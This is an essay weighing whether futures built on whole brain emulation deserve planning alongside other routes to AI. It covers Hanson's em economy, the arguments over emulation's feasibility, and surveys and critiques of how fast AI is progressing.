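# Whether futures built on brain emulation deserve serious planning alongside other routes to artificial intelligence

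## What a brain emulation is and what a future built on them would look like

A whole brain emulation is a computer model that copies a particular brain closely enough to think and act as that brain did. Nobody has yet built a complete one for a human or any other animal. Emulation matters to forecasts of artificial intelligence (AI) because a working copy of a person's brain could do that person's job. It would amount to human-level AI, meaning AI that can do nearly all the cognitive work people do, without anyone having to design its intelligence.

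In *If Uploads Come First* (1994), the economist Robin Hanson argued that copies of human brains might arrive before engineers work out how to build human-level AI, and that the economy would change drastically if the copies came first. Most people who study the question today expect the opposite order. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* (2026), a memo on the forum LessWrong, predicts artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly human-level AI) within 20 years, and probably within five to ten, and describes a human emulation as unlikely to come sooner.

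The remaining dispute is whether the less likely route still merits planning. Defence planners prepare for scenarios that are "plausible, consequential, and demanding of preparation" without first agreeing on their probabilities, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a study for the research organisation RAND. Hanson told the journalist John Horgan, in *When Simulations Replace Reality*, that if the future deserves a hundred books of scenarios, any scenario with at least a one percent chance deserves one.

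### Emulation and simulation

In computer science, an emulator is a program that makes a new computer behave like an old one, so that the old software runs on it unchanged. Sandberg and Bostrom applied the term to brains in *Whole Brain Emulation* (2008), a technical report usually called the Roadmap. In their usage, a simulation mimics a system's outward results, while an emulation also mimics the internal causes of those results, at some suitable level of detail.

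They give the distinction a mathematical form. Let x(t) be the state of a system at time t, I its inputs and O its outputs. One rule, f, turns the present state and inputs into the next state, and another rule, g, turns the state into outputs:

x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)),  O(t) = g(x(t))

A second system, with its own rules F and G, simulates the first if it gives the same outputs, within a tolerance, when it starts from a matching state and receives the same inputs. It emulates the first only if F also matches the first system's rule f, apart from a one-to-one relabelling of states. This condition rules out a model that produces the right outputs through a different internal process. Brains are probably chaotic, so even an excellent copy would eventually drift from the original. Sandberg and Bostrom therefore suggest a looser standard, under which the model's errors should be smaller than the brain's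 random noise. The copy would then stay within the range of things the original might have done.

*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) adopts the same distinction and illustrates it with a diary. Suppose someone trains a large language model, a system that learns statistical patterns in text, on one person's diary. The model may reproduce the writer's style and opinions convincingly. But the diary contains too little information to specify the writer's brain, so if someone asks the model about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, it will most likely make up something plausible. An emulation would recall the memory or report that there was none.

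A much fuller record would not solve the problem. Sandberg and Bostrom estimate that recording a person's experiences and actions over a lifetime would yield fewer than 2 × 10¹⁴ bits. A brain has at least 10¹⁴ synapses, the junctions through which neurons signal to each other, and a model has to specify which of some 10²² possible connections each synapse makes and how strong it is.

How much detail an emulation needs is an open question. The Roadmap assumes what physicists call scale separation, meaning that there is a level between the atom and the whole brain below which finer detail does not affect behaviour. Computers have such a level, since one can follow the bits without tracking the electric currents. If brains have none, emulation is infeasible. Most participants at the workshop behind the Roadmap guessed that the right level lay between networks of spiking neurons and the concentrations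 of chemicals inside cells.

In *Building Brains on a Computer*, an essay that accompanied the 2025 report, Schons says he thinks any viable emulation must include a wiring diagram of the neurons, some other cell types, modulatory systems such as hormones, an accurate model of neural activity, and plasticity, the lasting change in connections on which learning depends. No existing model has all of these. As a rule of thumb, Zanichelli and colleagues reserve the word "whole" for models with at least 90 percent of the neurons in the target brain. They treat faithfulness separately, because a model can have the right kind of internal machinery to count as an emulation and still be a poor copy.

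Hanson calls a working emulation of a particular human brain an "em". His economic argument needs ems that can do jobs. Sandberg and Bostrom call this standard social role-fit and list it separately from consciousness and personal identity. An em that drafted good contracts would compete with human lawyers whether or not it was conscious.

### Three routes to human-level AI

Eth (2017), in *The Technological Landscape Affecting Artificial General Intelligence*, distinguishes three main routes to AGI. In the first, which he calls "de novo" and most people would just call AI, programmers devise algorithms that yield intelligence. This route requires computing hardware and progress in AI research, and it includes today's language models. Schons compares these models to aeroplanes, which fly without copying the feathers and muscles of birds.

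Neuromorphic AI borrows important features of the brain's architecture without copying any one brain. Building it requires hardware and, above all, a conceptual understanding of how brains compute. Emulation requires less of that understanding but far more detail about the brain. Technicians scan a particular person's brain, translate the scan into a model and run the model on a computer. Eth expects this to take more computing power than neuromorphic AI, because the model has to reproduce so much of what the brain does. The border between the two is blurred, since a simulation of a generic human brain, not based on any particular person, falls somewhere in the middle.

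An em depends on three technologies, which Hanson listed for Horgan: brain scans with enough spatial and chemical resolution, models of how every kind of brain cell processes signals, and cheap, fast computers. None was good enough when he spoke, but he thought all three probably would be within about a century. In *The Age of Em* (2016), Hanson argues that the kind of transition depends on which technology is ready last. If computers are last, people will see a broad transition coming. If scanning is last, they will see a narrow one coming. If cell models are last, there could be a narrow transition that nobody anticipates, because the scans and computers would already be available.

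Zanichelli and colleagues divide the work into recording the activity of living brains, mapping brain structure, and running the resulting model in a real or virtual body. Hanson's three do not include recording living brains. This step matters because a wiring diagram shows which neurons connect, but researchers also need data on how those neurons fire before they can set the model's parameters and check its behaviour.

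### Hanson's em economy

In this scenario, anyone with spare hardware can copy an em, and the copy starts with all the original's memories and skills. An employer could train a single em for a job and then make a million workers from it. Hanson's 1994 essay uses the example of an em who works as a contract lawyer to explain how copying affects wages. An investor offers to lend the money for a copy's hardware. The lawyer agrees if she thinks the copy would earn enough to repay the loan and still find life worth living. Even a few lawyers who reason this way will keep making copies until the wage falls to the lowest that any of them will accept, and by then a large fraction of all contract lawyers may be copies of one person. In his later book, Hanson estimates that once about 1,000 people have been scanned and about 1,000 useful tweaks to their minds are available, almost all wages fall to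 within a factor of four of the cost of renting an em's hardware and utilities. He calls such wages Malthusian, and notes that most humans before the industrial era lived on them.

Growth speeds up because factories can make workers as fast as they make machines. Hanson estimates that the em economy would double every few weeks, based on the time factories take to duplicate their own mass and on how growth accelerated between the forager, farming and industrial eras. Most wages go to the 1,000 most productive "clans", each consisting of all the copies of one original human. (In 1994 he had imagined a few dozen originals filling almost all the jobs.) Much of the work is done by "spurs", copies that an em makes at the start of a working day and that retire or end when the day is over. A typical em thinks about 1,000 times as fast as a human, and the Future of Life Institute's *Robin Hanson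 on The Age of Em* (2016) describes the era as a thousand years of experience in two calendar years. Ordinary humans can no longer earn wages. Their total wealth still rises fast because they own assets in a booming economy, but those who had only their labour to sell would need other support.

This future requires a long gap between the first ems and human-level AI of any other kind. Hanson assumes that conventional AI is less than halfway to human ability when ems arrive, and that the em economy doubles many times before AI software catches up. Eth points out that in this gap, ems have to become cheaper than human labour for most jobs and the economy then has to more or less settle into its new pattern, while the ems themselves may be working on the AI that would replace them. If ems arrived only a year or two before human-level conventional AI, the world Hanson describes might never develop.

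### From Bernal to the 2025 report

Sandberg and Bostrom trace the idea of brain emulation to 1929, before digital computers existed, when the scientist J. D. Bernal imagined people replacing their brain cells one at a time with synthetic parts. The roboticist Hans Moravec brought the subject to a wider public in 1988 with his book *Mind Children*. A year later, Ralph Merkle made the first careful technical analysis and predicted that a complete map of the human brain's cellular connections was "only a few decades away".

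These writers were mainly interested in whether a brain could be copied and how. Hanson's essay, published in the magazine *Extropy*, assumed that it would be and asked what would happen to wages, population and politics. Sandberg and Bostrom credit the essay as the first look at the economics. The essay also assumed that AI is very hard. Hanson said he based this on his impression from nine years of AI research, and he acknowledged that many AI researchers disagreed.

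The Roadmap of 2008 returned to the engineering, setting aside philosophy and social consequences to work out which technologies an emulation would need. It grew out of a workshop at Oxford in May 2007 that both Merkle and Hanson attended. The Roadmap admitted that much of it was speculative, but justified the effort partly by pointing to Hanson's economics: "Even low probability events of such magnitude merit investigation." It also said that emulation had a well-defined goal, whereas AI at the time offered no clear measure of how far off success was.

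Hanson expanded his essay into a book, *The Age of Em* (2016, revised 2018). The book assumes that ems are cheap and applies standard results from economics, physics and other fields to work out how they would live. It is a consistent description of one possible future, and Hanson told Horgan that it may not happen.

By the time Zanichelli and colleagues reviewed the field in September 2025, the rate at which researchers can collect data from living neurons had risen about a hundredfold since 2008. Reconstructing one neuron had cost an estimated $16,500 in the original wiring diagram of the worm *C. elegans*, but cost about $100 in recent work on larval zebrafish. Yet fewer than 500 people worldwide were working directly on emulation. Schons writes that he came to the subject hoping emulation could reduce the risks of advanced AI. He has become less sure of that because AI is moving so fast,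 and now puts more weight on what brain models could do for neuroscience and medicine. He expects the first human emulation within the next few decades.

### Possible, first, or important anyway

Arguments about emulation often mix up three questions that need different evidence. One is whether emulation is possible, which depends on facts about brains, such as whether scale separation holds, and on what instruments and computers can achieve. Experiments on small animals provide direct evidence on this question, but the speed of AI research provides little, except where AI helps with emulation research.

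Brain emulation could be feasible and still arrive after other forms of artificial intelligence. *Futures with Digital Minds* (Caviola and Saad, 2025) surveyed 67 experts about computer systems capable of subjective experience. They rated brain simulations the most likely kind to be capable of it in principle, with a median estimate of 88 percent, against 70 percent for machine learning systems. But when asked which kind would exist first, they gave brain simulations 15 percent and machine learning 50 percent. The survey asked about experience rather than the ability to do jobs, and its participants were probably more interested in digital minds than most experts are. Even so, their confidence that a brain simulation could have experiences did not lead them to expect one early.

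It is harder to tell from Hanson's work whether emulation would matter if another form of human-level AI came first. In his 1994 essay, the em era ends once human-level AI is available at a competitive hardware cost or people understand brains well enough to redesign them. If such AI were on sale before the first em, employers would have little reason to hire ems, and the wage changes he predicts would never begin. The 2026 memo expresses doubt that emulations would help much with the risks of the first transition to AGI, but leaves open whether they could be useful later, for instance as a reference for what humans value. Other uses do not depend on which technology arrives first. A faithful model of a brain would let doctors test psychiatric treatments on a computer, and some people would want a back-up copy of themselves.

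## The argument that a brain can be copied before intelligence is understood

People can often copy things they could not have designed. The theoretical case for expecting brain emulations before other human-level AI applies this observation to brains. Hanson made the case in 1994, and the philosopher Chalmers later formalized part of it in *The Singularity* (2010). The argument runs as follows.

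1. Human brains already produce intelligence, and they do it by physical processes.
2. Copying a brain requires an understanding of its parts and of how they affect one another. It does not require a theory of how the whole brain produces intelligence.
3. Technicians will be able to scan the parts of a particular brain and model them well enough for the copy to act like the original.
4. Designing human-level AI depends on other knowledge, which researchers may still lack when the scans and models are ready.

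If all four premises hold, emulation can succeed while AI design is stuck. The premises about brains support only the claim that emulation would work, so the claim about which technology comes first depends on the last premise, which is about AI design.

### Porting a program

Hanson compares copying a brain to moving a program from an old computer to a new one. Programmers could watch the old program, guess how it works and write a new one that does the same things. Or they could write an emulator and keep using the old program, which he told Horgan they can do "without understanding how the old software works". Miller (2012) writes in *Singularity Rising* that someone with an Atari emulator can play any of the old video games on a modern computer without knowing why a particular game has blue dots in it.

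In this comparison, AI researchers are writing a new program, and the makers of an em are porting an existing one. Porting still requires knowing the language the original was written in. For a brain, that language is the behaviour of small units, which might be synapses, cells or clusters of cells. Each unit has a limited number of internal states and ways to interact with its neighbours, and a model of the unit describes how those interactions change its state. Hanson accepted that good models might be hard to find, but argued that they should exist because ordinary physics and biochemistry are finite and local, and brain states stay stable under small disturbances.

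Chalmers notes that beyond a certain point, better emulation of brains does not produce more intelligent systems, whereas a better learning algorithm probably would. Faster hardware would speed up an emulation made without understanding the brain, but to make it more intelligent, someone would have to learn enough about how it works to change it.

### Whether a computer can do what a brain does

Chalmers defends the argument's starting point, that a machine can match the brain. He argues that the human brain is itself a machine, that people will be able to emulate it within centuries, and that an emulation would be AI, by which he means a system at least as intelligent as an average human. He therefore expects AI within that time unless disasters or deliberate decisions stop people from using the ability. His evidence that the brain is a machine is that every other organ appears to be a system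 of parts that obey physical laws. He adds that a computer can simulate microscopic physical processes as closely as one likes.

Some philosophers and scientists deny this. J. R. Lucas argued from Gödel's theorem, a mathematical result about the limits of formal systems, that humans are more sophisticated than any machine. Roger Penrose holds that the brain relies on quantum processes that no algorithm can reproduce. Chalmers replies that Penrose still regards the brain as a physical mechanism, so engineers could in principle build artificial systems that exploit the same processes. That reply supports AI in general better than it supports ems, because a device that exploited those processes would not be a computer model of a brain. Anyone who expects ems on ordinary hardware has to hold that Penrose is wrong. The physicist Richard Jones is otherwise hostile to the idea of ems, but in *Your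 mind will not be uploaded* (2014) he finds it hard to see how the delicate quantum states that Penrose's theory requires could survive in the warm, wet interior of a cell.

John Searle and Ned Block raised a different doubt, that a perfect imitation of a person's behaviour might have no understanding or consciousness behind it. Chalmers rejects this doubt, but he also shows that the argument doesn't need to resolve it if intelligence is measured purely by what a system does. Hanson takes the same approach, and adds that an em would act as if it had feelings, because the original brain did. Chalmers leaves one objection open, though he sees little evidence for it, which is that some non-physical part of the mind affects the brain in ways that nobody can emulate.

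### Understanding the parts but not the whole

Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who co-wrote the Roadmap, described the procedure in The Conversation's *Five ways the superintelligence revolution might happen* (2014). Technicians would freeze or vitrify a brain, slice it thinly and scan the slices with an array of microscopes. Image-recognition software would trace the connections, and programmers would combine this map with models of each type of neuron. He thought this would take very sophisticated technology "but no new deep theoretical breakthrough".

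The writer Tim Lee argued that comparing brain emulation to porting software overlooks the breakthrough emulation would require. One computer can emulate another because human designers wrote a specification that lists which details of the machine matter. The brain has no such specification, so a modeller has to guess which details to leave out, and small errors in modelling each neuron would grow into large ones across the brain, just as small errors ruin long-range weather forecasts.

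In *Signal Mappers Decouple*, a blog post answering Lee, Hanson replied that brains, unlike the weather, evolved to process signals. To work reliably, any device that turns inputs into particular outputs has to shield its signals from its other physical properties. An emulator therefore has to reproduce only the signals and how each part transforms them, which is a tiny fraction of what physically happens in the brain. He pointed out that people can still do most jobs after a knock on the head, or with moderate amounts of drugs in their blood that interfere with the brain's signalling chemicals. He also cited the 200,000 people who then had artificial ears, which work without simulating the physics of a real ear.

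Lee answered that Hanson had changed his claim, because copying a brain does require understanding how it works if someone first has to discover which signals matter and what each part does with them. Hanson replied that the copier would need a decent model of how each cell type processes signals, but no understanding of how the brain works above that level.

Lee's point weakens the premise without refuting it. The artificial ear is a less helpful example than Hanson suggests, because its designers knew what an ear is for and could check their device by asking patients what they heard. Nobody can say what a given cell deep in the cortex is for, so modellers would have to judge their work by comparing it with recordings of real cells. That is a large neuroscience research programme, but a different one from discovering how to design a mind.

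### Whether the necessary detail is molecular

Jones challenges the assumption that a brain simulation can stop at the level of cells. He compares the brain with the processor in a mobile phone. Engineers can predict a chip's outputs almost perfectly before it is made, even though every chip differs at the level of atoms and a quantum simulation of the whole chip is out of the question. They can do this because they designed the circuit elements with sharp thresholds, which keep the logic separate from the physics underneath. Jones sees no reason to expect such a separation in an evolved brain, because when a person learns something, the signals physically remodel the synapses that carry them.

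Jones concludes that the molecule is the basic unit of information processing in living things. A single protein can act as a logic gate, because the chemicals bound to it determine whether it speeds up a reaction, and the products of that reaction can switch other proteins on or off. An amoeba, which has no neurons, finds food this way. Neurons added fast electrical signals to this older machinery without replacing it. Jones expects scientists to map all the connections of a dead human brain, perhaps within decades, but the map would lack the brain's electrical and molecular state. The parameters in the equations for a synapse differ between synapses and change over time, so without a molecular account someone would have to measure them one by one. He says no foreseeable computer could simulate the whole brain at the molecular scale.

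Hanson answered in *Reply to Jones on Ems* that evolution also builds in modules and reuses general-purpose parts. Bodies have separate organs, one main type of muscle that serves many purposes, and one main system of fast signals. Engineers already use programmable chips whose connections change with the data they process. Bones, muscles and lungs consist of molecules too, but doctors have replaced the functions of many organs without modelling them molecule by molecule. Jones regards the random jostling of molecules as essential to how cells compute, but a program can imitate it with random numbers.

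Jones and Hanson disagree partly because they set different standards of success. Jones asks for a simulation that nobody could tell from the person by its outputs, and that would predict what the person does next. Hanson wants a worker, and says the equivalent of a human brain on mild drugs would be good enough. Jones's case is much weaker if an emulation only has to meet Hanson's standard.

It still has force for memory. An artificial lung does not need to store anything, but a lawyer's synapses differ from one another partly because of what she has learned, and a model that gave every synapse average properties would not preserve her knowledge of the law. An em therefore needs a scan that captures those differences. They may be visible under a microscope, for example in the size of a synapse, or they may lie in molecular states that the scan destroys. Reasoning about evolution cannot show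 which is the case. Jones is confident that nobody now alive will be uploaded, but he is much less certain that uploading can never happen.

### Mandelbaum's dilemma

The philosopher Eric Mandelbaum starts from the same premise about parts and wholes, which Sandberg calls "nonorganicism". In *Everything and More* (Mandelbaum, 2022), he argues that this premise makes emulation look easier than other routes to superintelligence, but that brain chemistry may undermine the premise. To give emulation its best chance, he grants that every mental event is a physical event. He also dismisses the common objection that a mind needs a body, since anyone able to copy a whole brain could surely give it simulated limbs and senses.

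Mandelbaum disputes the idea that a connectome, the map of a brain's neurons and synapses, would be enough to reproduce a mind. A connectome leaves out serotonin, dopamine, hormones and many other chemicals that change how neurons behave. In the worm *C. elegans*, such chemicals act on every neuron and synapse and can switch a whole circuit on or off. Drugs can make a person sleepy, calm or excited, probably without altering the connectome. He finds it implausible that chemistry could change the basic function of every neuron without affecting the mind.

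He says this leaves two options. The first is "subneural functionalism", the view that the role each part plays is still what matters about a mind, but the relevant parts are smaller than neurons. Emulation remains possible on this view, but the smaller the parts, the more scientists have to know and record, and the less advantage emulation has over other routes. If the copy has to match the brain molecule for molecule, he considers the project unfeasible for the foreseeable future.

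The second option is the biological theory of consciousness, which Block defends. In this theory, conscious experience depends on the specific biological machinery of brains, so a computer running the same functions would have none. One argument for it comes from an experiment in which people briefly see three rows of four letters. If the experimenter then points to any one row, they can name three or four of its letters, but without a cue they can name only three or four of the twelve. Block infers that people consciously see more than they can report. If so, that rules out a rival theory that would suit emulation, in which consciousness is simply information available for report. Mandelbaum considers the biological theory one of the few serious candidates but does not claim that it is true.

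An em without feelings might be less useful because it might want nothing, since wanting something seems to involve feeling a certain way. "Cognition without conation is just a spinning wheel connected to nothing," he writes, using "conation" to mean the will to act. Many theories also hold that a being without desires cannot have beliefs. In that case, the copies would be giant calculators that nobody understood or knew how to direct.

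Many people who work on emulation, including Schons and most participants in the Roadmap workshop, already accept a mild form of the first option, because they expect to need more than a wiring map. Mandelbaum's evidence supports them, but it does not show that a model has to represent single molecules. A program can represent the concentration of testosterone or serotonin in a piece of tissue with a number. No one yet knows how many such numbers an em would need or how finely they vary from place to place.

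The argument about motivation is less convincing. A model built from wiring alone might well be listless, but the cause would be the missing chemistry, and it would be a bad emulation on any theory of consciousness. Hanson similarly predicted in 1994 that copies that got the hormonal regulation of emotions wrong would probably go crazy or attempt suicide. If a model does include the effects of that chemistry on neurons, it should work whenever the original would have, whether or not it feels anything. The em would stay idle only if feelings influenced behaviour in some way that a complete model of the physical causes leaves out, which is hard to reconcile with the physicalism that Mandelbaum grants at the start. The biological theory is a serious problem for people who hope to survive as uploads, but a much smaller one for Hanson's economics.

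### Separate bottlenecks

Even if emulation works, it comes first only if the other routes take longer. Eth compares what each route needs.

| Route | Computing power | Knowledge | Tools for studying brains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional AI | Required | Algorithms that yield intelligence | None required |
| Neuromorphic AI | Required | General principles of how brains process information | Helpful, but existing kinds may be enough |
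| Whole brain emulation | Required, and probably more than for neuromorphic AI | Detailed behaviour of the brain's parts | Probes that record activity inside cells and synapses of a living brain |

Computing hardware is the only major technology that all three routes require directly, so a halt on one route need not halt another. If AI researchers were stuck for lack of an idea, microscopes could still improve and biologists could still work out how each type of cell behaves. AI researchers could also carry on if neuroscience stalled.

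The routes are not completely independent, though. Eth notes that AI research helps neuroscience and nanotechnology, and Bostrom's procedure relies on image-recognition software to trace neurons. Long stagnation in AI would therefore slow emulation too. Rapid progress in AI would help emulation, but it would help conventional AI more directly. Slow progress in hardware would hurt every route, probably emulation most.

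### Aeroplanes and learning machines

Critics of emulation often point out that engineers built aircraft by working out how wings produce lift, without having to scan a bird. Engineers also built submarines, cars and solar panels without copying living things. If intelligence has principles as general as those of lift, people will probably find them and build something simpler than a brain long before they can copy one.

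Defenders can reply that the machine that is easier to build may not come first, because the principle behind it may take centuries to find. They can also argue that flight is a narrow goal that anyone can define without mentioning birds, whereas a machine that does human jobs needs a huge amount of knowledge about people and their surroundings, much of which people use without being able to state it. A brain already contains this knowledge, and a copy would inherit it.

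This reply was stronger when the alternative to copying a brain was to write an intelligent program by hand. But as Chalmers noted in 2010, programmers can also create a simple system and let it learn, or produce an intelligent one by artificial evolution. Bostrom wrote in 2014 that massive amounts of hardware could to some extent substitute for deep mathematical insight. He considered this dangerous because the builders might succeed without fully understanding what they had built. Today's language models are produced by letting a system learn, and much of their knowledge of human life comes from text that people have written.

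Emulation is therefore not the only route to AI that does not require a theory of intelligence. Hanson assumed in 1994 that AI is very hard to design, but that assumption is no longer enough to conclude that emulations will come first. Machine learning would also have to fall short for as long as it takes to scan and model a brain. Whether AI progress is that slow is an empirical question.

### Neuromorphic AI on the way to a copy

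Another objection is that even if emulation would work and AI research stalled, researchers would build something other than an emulation first, because they would learn how brains compute while trying to copy one.

Bostrom pointed out in The Conversation that people already knew the brain is a neural network that learns from rewards and processes perceptions in a hierarchy. He suggested that a few more such principles might be enough for someone to build a neuromorphic AI. He expected work on emulation to "spill over into neuromorphic AI" before it produced even a crude and distorted human-like mind. In *Superintelligence* (2014), he concluded that even someone who wanted emulation as soon as possible should not assume that funding it would bring it about, since the money might produce neuromorphic AI instead.

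Eth explains that the partial copy is easier because a neuromorphic system does not have to match any particular brain. Its builders can ignore the role of many small components, and where they do not understand what a brain region does, they can substitute a different algorithm that does the same general task. The makers of an em cannot take these shortcuts, and Eth doubts that they can succeed without nanoscale probes inside living brains, because so much of the brain's processing happens within cells and synapses. He thinks early investment in such probes could make emulation arrive first. Neuromorphic AI and emulation draw on similar science and would probably arrive close together, and the probes would help emulation more.

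A comment below Katja Grace's *Superintelligence Reading Group 3* (2014), an online summary of part of Bostrom's book, supports emulation by comparing it to picking the lock on an advanced civilisation's nanotechnology. People who slowly improved their lock-picking tools would gain nothing for years and then everything at once. Copying a brain might similarly produce little until the copy works. But unlike the lock-pickers, who learn nothing about the contents until the door opens, brain researchers learn from every piece they map. A model of even one region is much easier to experiment on than living tissue, because researchers can stop it, alter it and run it again.

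How much researchers would learn before completing a copy depends on what intelligence is like. If a few principles explain most of it, researchers will probably notice them long before they have a complete copy. Hanson leans toward the opposite view. He described human desires to Horgan as part of the "spaghetti code that evolution gave humans", meaning a tangle with no tidy design. If the whole brain is like that, partial knowledge might yield only partial abilities, and the complete copy could still come first. Nobody knows which description is closer to the truth. Even so, the neuromorphic objection weakens Hanson's ordering more than Jones's or Mandelbaum's objections do, because it applies even if emulation is entirely feasible.

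The theoretical argument shows that an emulation-first future is coherent, but not that it is likely. Copying a brain and designing a mind take different knowledge, and nothing in physics or logic requires people to learn how to design a mind first. Chalmers says his own arguments "do not tell us how AI will first be attained". Someone could accept all of Hanson's reasoning about brains and still give emulation a one percent chance of coming first. To judge the likelihood, we need estimates of when scans, cell models and computers will all be good enough for an em, and of the chance that neither conventional nor neuromorphic AI will have reached human level by then.

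## Whether AI progress is as slow as the argument needs

In 1994 Hanson relied on his own impression of AI research when he claimed that human-level AI is very hard to design. In August 2012, nineteen years after leaving the field, he presented a paper at a conference on probability in AI. *AI Progress Estimate* describes the most impressive demonstration he saw there, a program that wrote sentences about short videos. Human judges rated 27 percent of the sentences as true and 8 percent as describing something important in the video, which Hanson thought was good for such a hard problem. He guessed that over the previous twenty years AI had covered 5 to 10 percent of the distance from its starting point to human ability, with no noticeable acceleration.

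Over the next five years Hanson put the same question to other researchers he met at conferences, workshops and private events. At the pace most of them described, human-level AI would take centuries. He expected the technology for ems within about a century, so ems would arrive well before human-level AI.

### Five percent in twenty years

About fifteen researchers, each with some twenty years in their subfield, answered Hanson's survey. He asked them to judge the subfield as people had defined it twenty years earlier, because anyone looking back can pick out areas that happened to do well. AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, lists the answers in its *Hanson AI Expert Survey*.

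| Year | Researcher | Subfield | Distance covered in 20 years | Change in pace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | A few conference attendees | Probability in AI | 5–10% | None |
| 2012 | Melanie Mitchell | Analogical reasoning | 5% | None |
| 2012 | Murray Shanahan | Knowledge representation | 10% | None |
| 2013 | Wendy Hall | Computer-assisted training | Under 1% | No answer |
| 2013 | Claire Cardie | Natural language processing | 20% | No answer |
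| 2013 | Boi Faltings | Constraint satisfaction | Already past human level | No answer |
| 2014 | Aaron Dollar | Robotic grasping | Under 1% | Faster |
| 2014 | Timothy Meese | Early human vision | 5% | Slower |
| 2015 | Francesca Rossi | Constraint reasoning | 10% | Slower |
| 2015 | Margaret Boden | None in particular | 5% | No answer |
| 2015 | David Kelley | Big data analysis | 5% | Faster |
| 2016 | Henry Kautz | Language | 10% | Faster |
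| 2016 | Jeff Legault | Robotics | 5% | Faster |
| 2017 | Thore Husfeldt | Explanations people can understand | Under 0.5% | No answer |

To turn such an answer into a forecast, Hanson assumed that progress continues at a constant rate:

total years needed = 20 / share of the distance covered

An answer of 10 percent gives 200 years, and 5 percent gives 400. In *The Age of Em*, Hanson therefore wrote that half of the subfields would need two to four centuries to reach human level. He thought a broadly capable AI would probably take longer, since it would need human ability in most subfields.

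AI Impacts' *Surveys on fractional progress towards HLAI* (human-level AI) repeated the division for each answer and subtracted the years already passed. Mitchell's 5 percent implies 400 years in all. Twenty of them had passed when she answered in 2012, and eight more by 2020, leaving 372 years, which is also the median for the whole sample.

Small differences in the answers greatly change the result of the division. Cardie and Kautz both judged progress on language, and their answers of 20 and 10 percent imply totals of 100 and 200 years. Husfeldt's half a percent implies at least 4,000. It is also unclear what someone is measuring when they say a field has come 5 percent of the way. Peter Norvig, another AI researcher Hanson asked, did not give a single figure. He said speech recognition and machine translation had gone from unusable to usable, finding relevant pages had far surpassed human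 ability in some respects, and deeper question answering still had far to go.

Four of the nine respondents who commented on the pace said it was speeding up. Everyone who commented in 2012 saw no change. Kelley, Kautz and Legault, who answered between July 2015 and July 2016, all reported acceleration within the previous two to five years. That was when researchers began to get much better results from deep learning, which trains many-layered neural networks on large amounts of data. Such a recent change has very little effect on a twenty-year average.

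AI Impacts asked machine learning researchers almost the same question in its 2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI, and the median of the 107 usable answers was much shorter, at 36 years from 2020. Two-thirds of the respondents said progress was accelerating. Hanson, who had asked only people with at least twenty years in their subfield, suggested that AI Impacts filter its sample the same way. Only eight respondents qualified, and their median was 142 years, compared with 24 years for the 69 respondents with less than ten years' experience.

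AI Impacts suggests that experienced researchers may give longer estimates because most of the progress was recent, so newcomers saw much of it in only a few years. Newcomers may also overrate the progress they have seen. Another difference is that the 2016 survey covered only machine learning researchers, leaving out fields such as analogical reasoning and knowledge representation, which might turn out to matter.

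Hanson's argument depends heavily on which figure is right. If ems take about a century, they could still arrive first with a 142-year wait for AI, but not with a 36-year wait.

### Another 372 years of the same growth

In 2021 Mark Xu, drawing on interviews with Carl Shulman, challenged the assumption behind all these figures that past progress can be extended in a straight line. Projecting the old rate forward also means assuming that whatever produced it will continue. Over the twenty years that Hanson's first respondents assessed, AI researchers' computing power grew about a thousandfold. Xu and Shulman worked out what another 372 years of similar growth would mean.

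1. The world economy has grown by about 3.5 percent a year. If it keeps doing so for 372 years, and spending on AI grows in step, the largest project will have about 10⁵ times as much money.
2. The price of a given amount of computation has fallen tenfold every 7.7 years. In 372 years it would fall tenfold about 48 times, so each dollar would buy 10⁴⁸ times as much.
3. Multiplying the two gives 10⁵³ times as much computation.
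4. Training GPT-3, a leading language model of 2020, took about 10²³ operations. The largest training run at the end of the period would therefore use about 10⁷⁶.

Xu and Shulman recognised that this exceeds physical limits. They also left out the rising share of the economy that goes to AI, which would have made the total larger. Even without that growth, 10⁷⁶ operations is vastly more than evolution needed to produce human intelligence. If Hanson's extrapolation were right, engineers who can plan, test and copy designs would need far more computation than blind trial and error did. The 142-year estimate implies about 10⁴³ operations, roughly the scale of evolution, which Xu and Shulman considered more arguable but still extremely high.

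Hanson is badly placed to object that AI lacks ideas rather than computing power, and that no amount of hardware would be enough without a theory of intelligence. He has suggested that there may always be plenty of decent ideas for better algorithms, and that researchers cannot explore most of them until hardware improves. He also measures AI progress by economic growth when he estimates how long the em era would last. The present economy doubles about every fifteen years, so three centuries contain twenty doublings. If ems arrive when AI is halfway to human level, ten doublings remain, and an em economy that doubles every month would complete them in ten months.

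His argument therefore needs AI progress to be slow, both for ems to arrive first and for them to have an era of their own before AI overtakes them. If AI needs only one or two more doublings when ems arrive, an economy that doubles monthly would finish the remaining work in weeks.

### Why steady growth can look slow until late

Xu and Shulman used the example of an investor to show how an answer of 10 percent from Hanson's respondents can lead to a bad forecast even if it is accurate. The investor starts with one dollar, earns 10 percent a year and wants ten billion dollars. After 217 years she has one billion, a tenth of her goal. If she multiplies 217 by ten, she will expect to need more than two thousand years in total. In fact she needs only 24 more years, because her money keeps growing at 10 percent a year.

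She would have made a good forecast if she had counted tenfold increases instead of dollars. Going from one dollar to ten is the first of the ten tenfold increases needed to reach ten billion, so it is a tenth of the way. It takes about 24 years, and ten times that is 240 years, close to the true total of 241.

AI researchers may judge the distance to human ability by what programs can do, rather than by how many times the inputs have multiplied. Xu and Shulman found a similar pattern in evolution. Chimpanzees appeared after more than 99 percent of the time evolution took to produce humans, and after more than 90 percent of the growth in brain size. Yet an expert shown an AI as capable as a chimpanzee would probably say it was much less than 90 percent of the way to a human.

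This removes the main reason to expect a wait of several centuries, but it does not give another date. A field that has covered 5 percent in twenty years might be close to the steep part of its growth or still far from it. Nobody could tell which in 2012, though there was much more evidence by 2026.

### The record to December 2026

If progress had continued at the rate Hanson's respondents reported, AI would have covered a further 3.5 to 7 percent of the distance between 2012 and 2026. Language is the easiest of the original subfields to check, and models now write and converse fluently in many languages. Mitchell had given 5 percent for analogical reasoning, which she studied partly through letter-string puzzles such as "If a becomes ab, what does z become?" By about 2023, a general-purpose language model from OpenAI could solve most such puzzles without special training. Progress in grasping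 objects with robot hands, which Dollar put at under 1 percent, is harder to measure.

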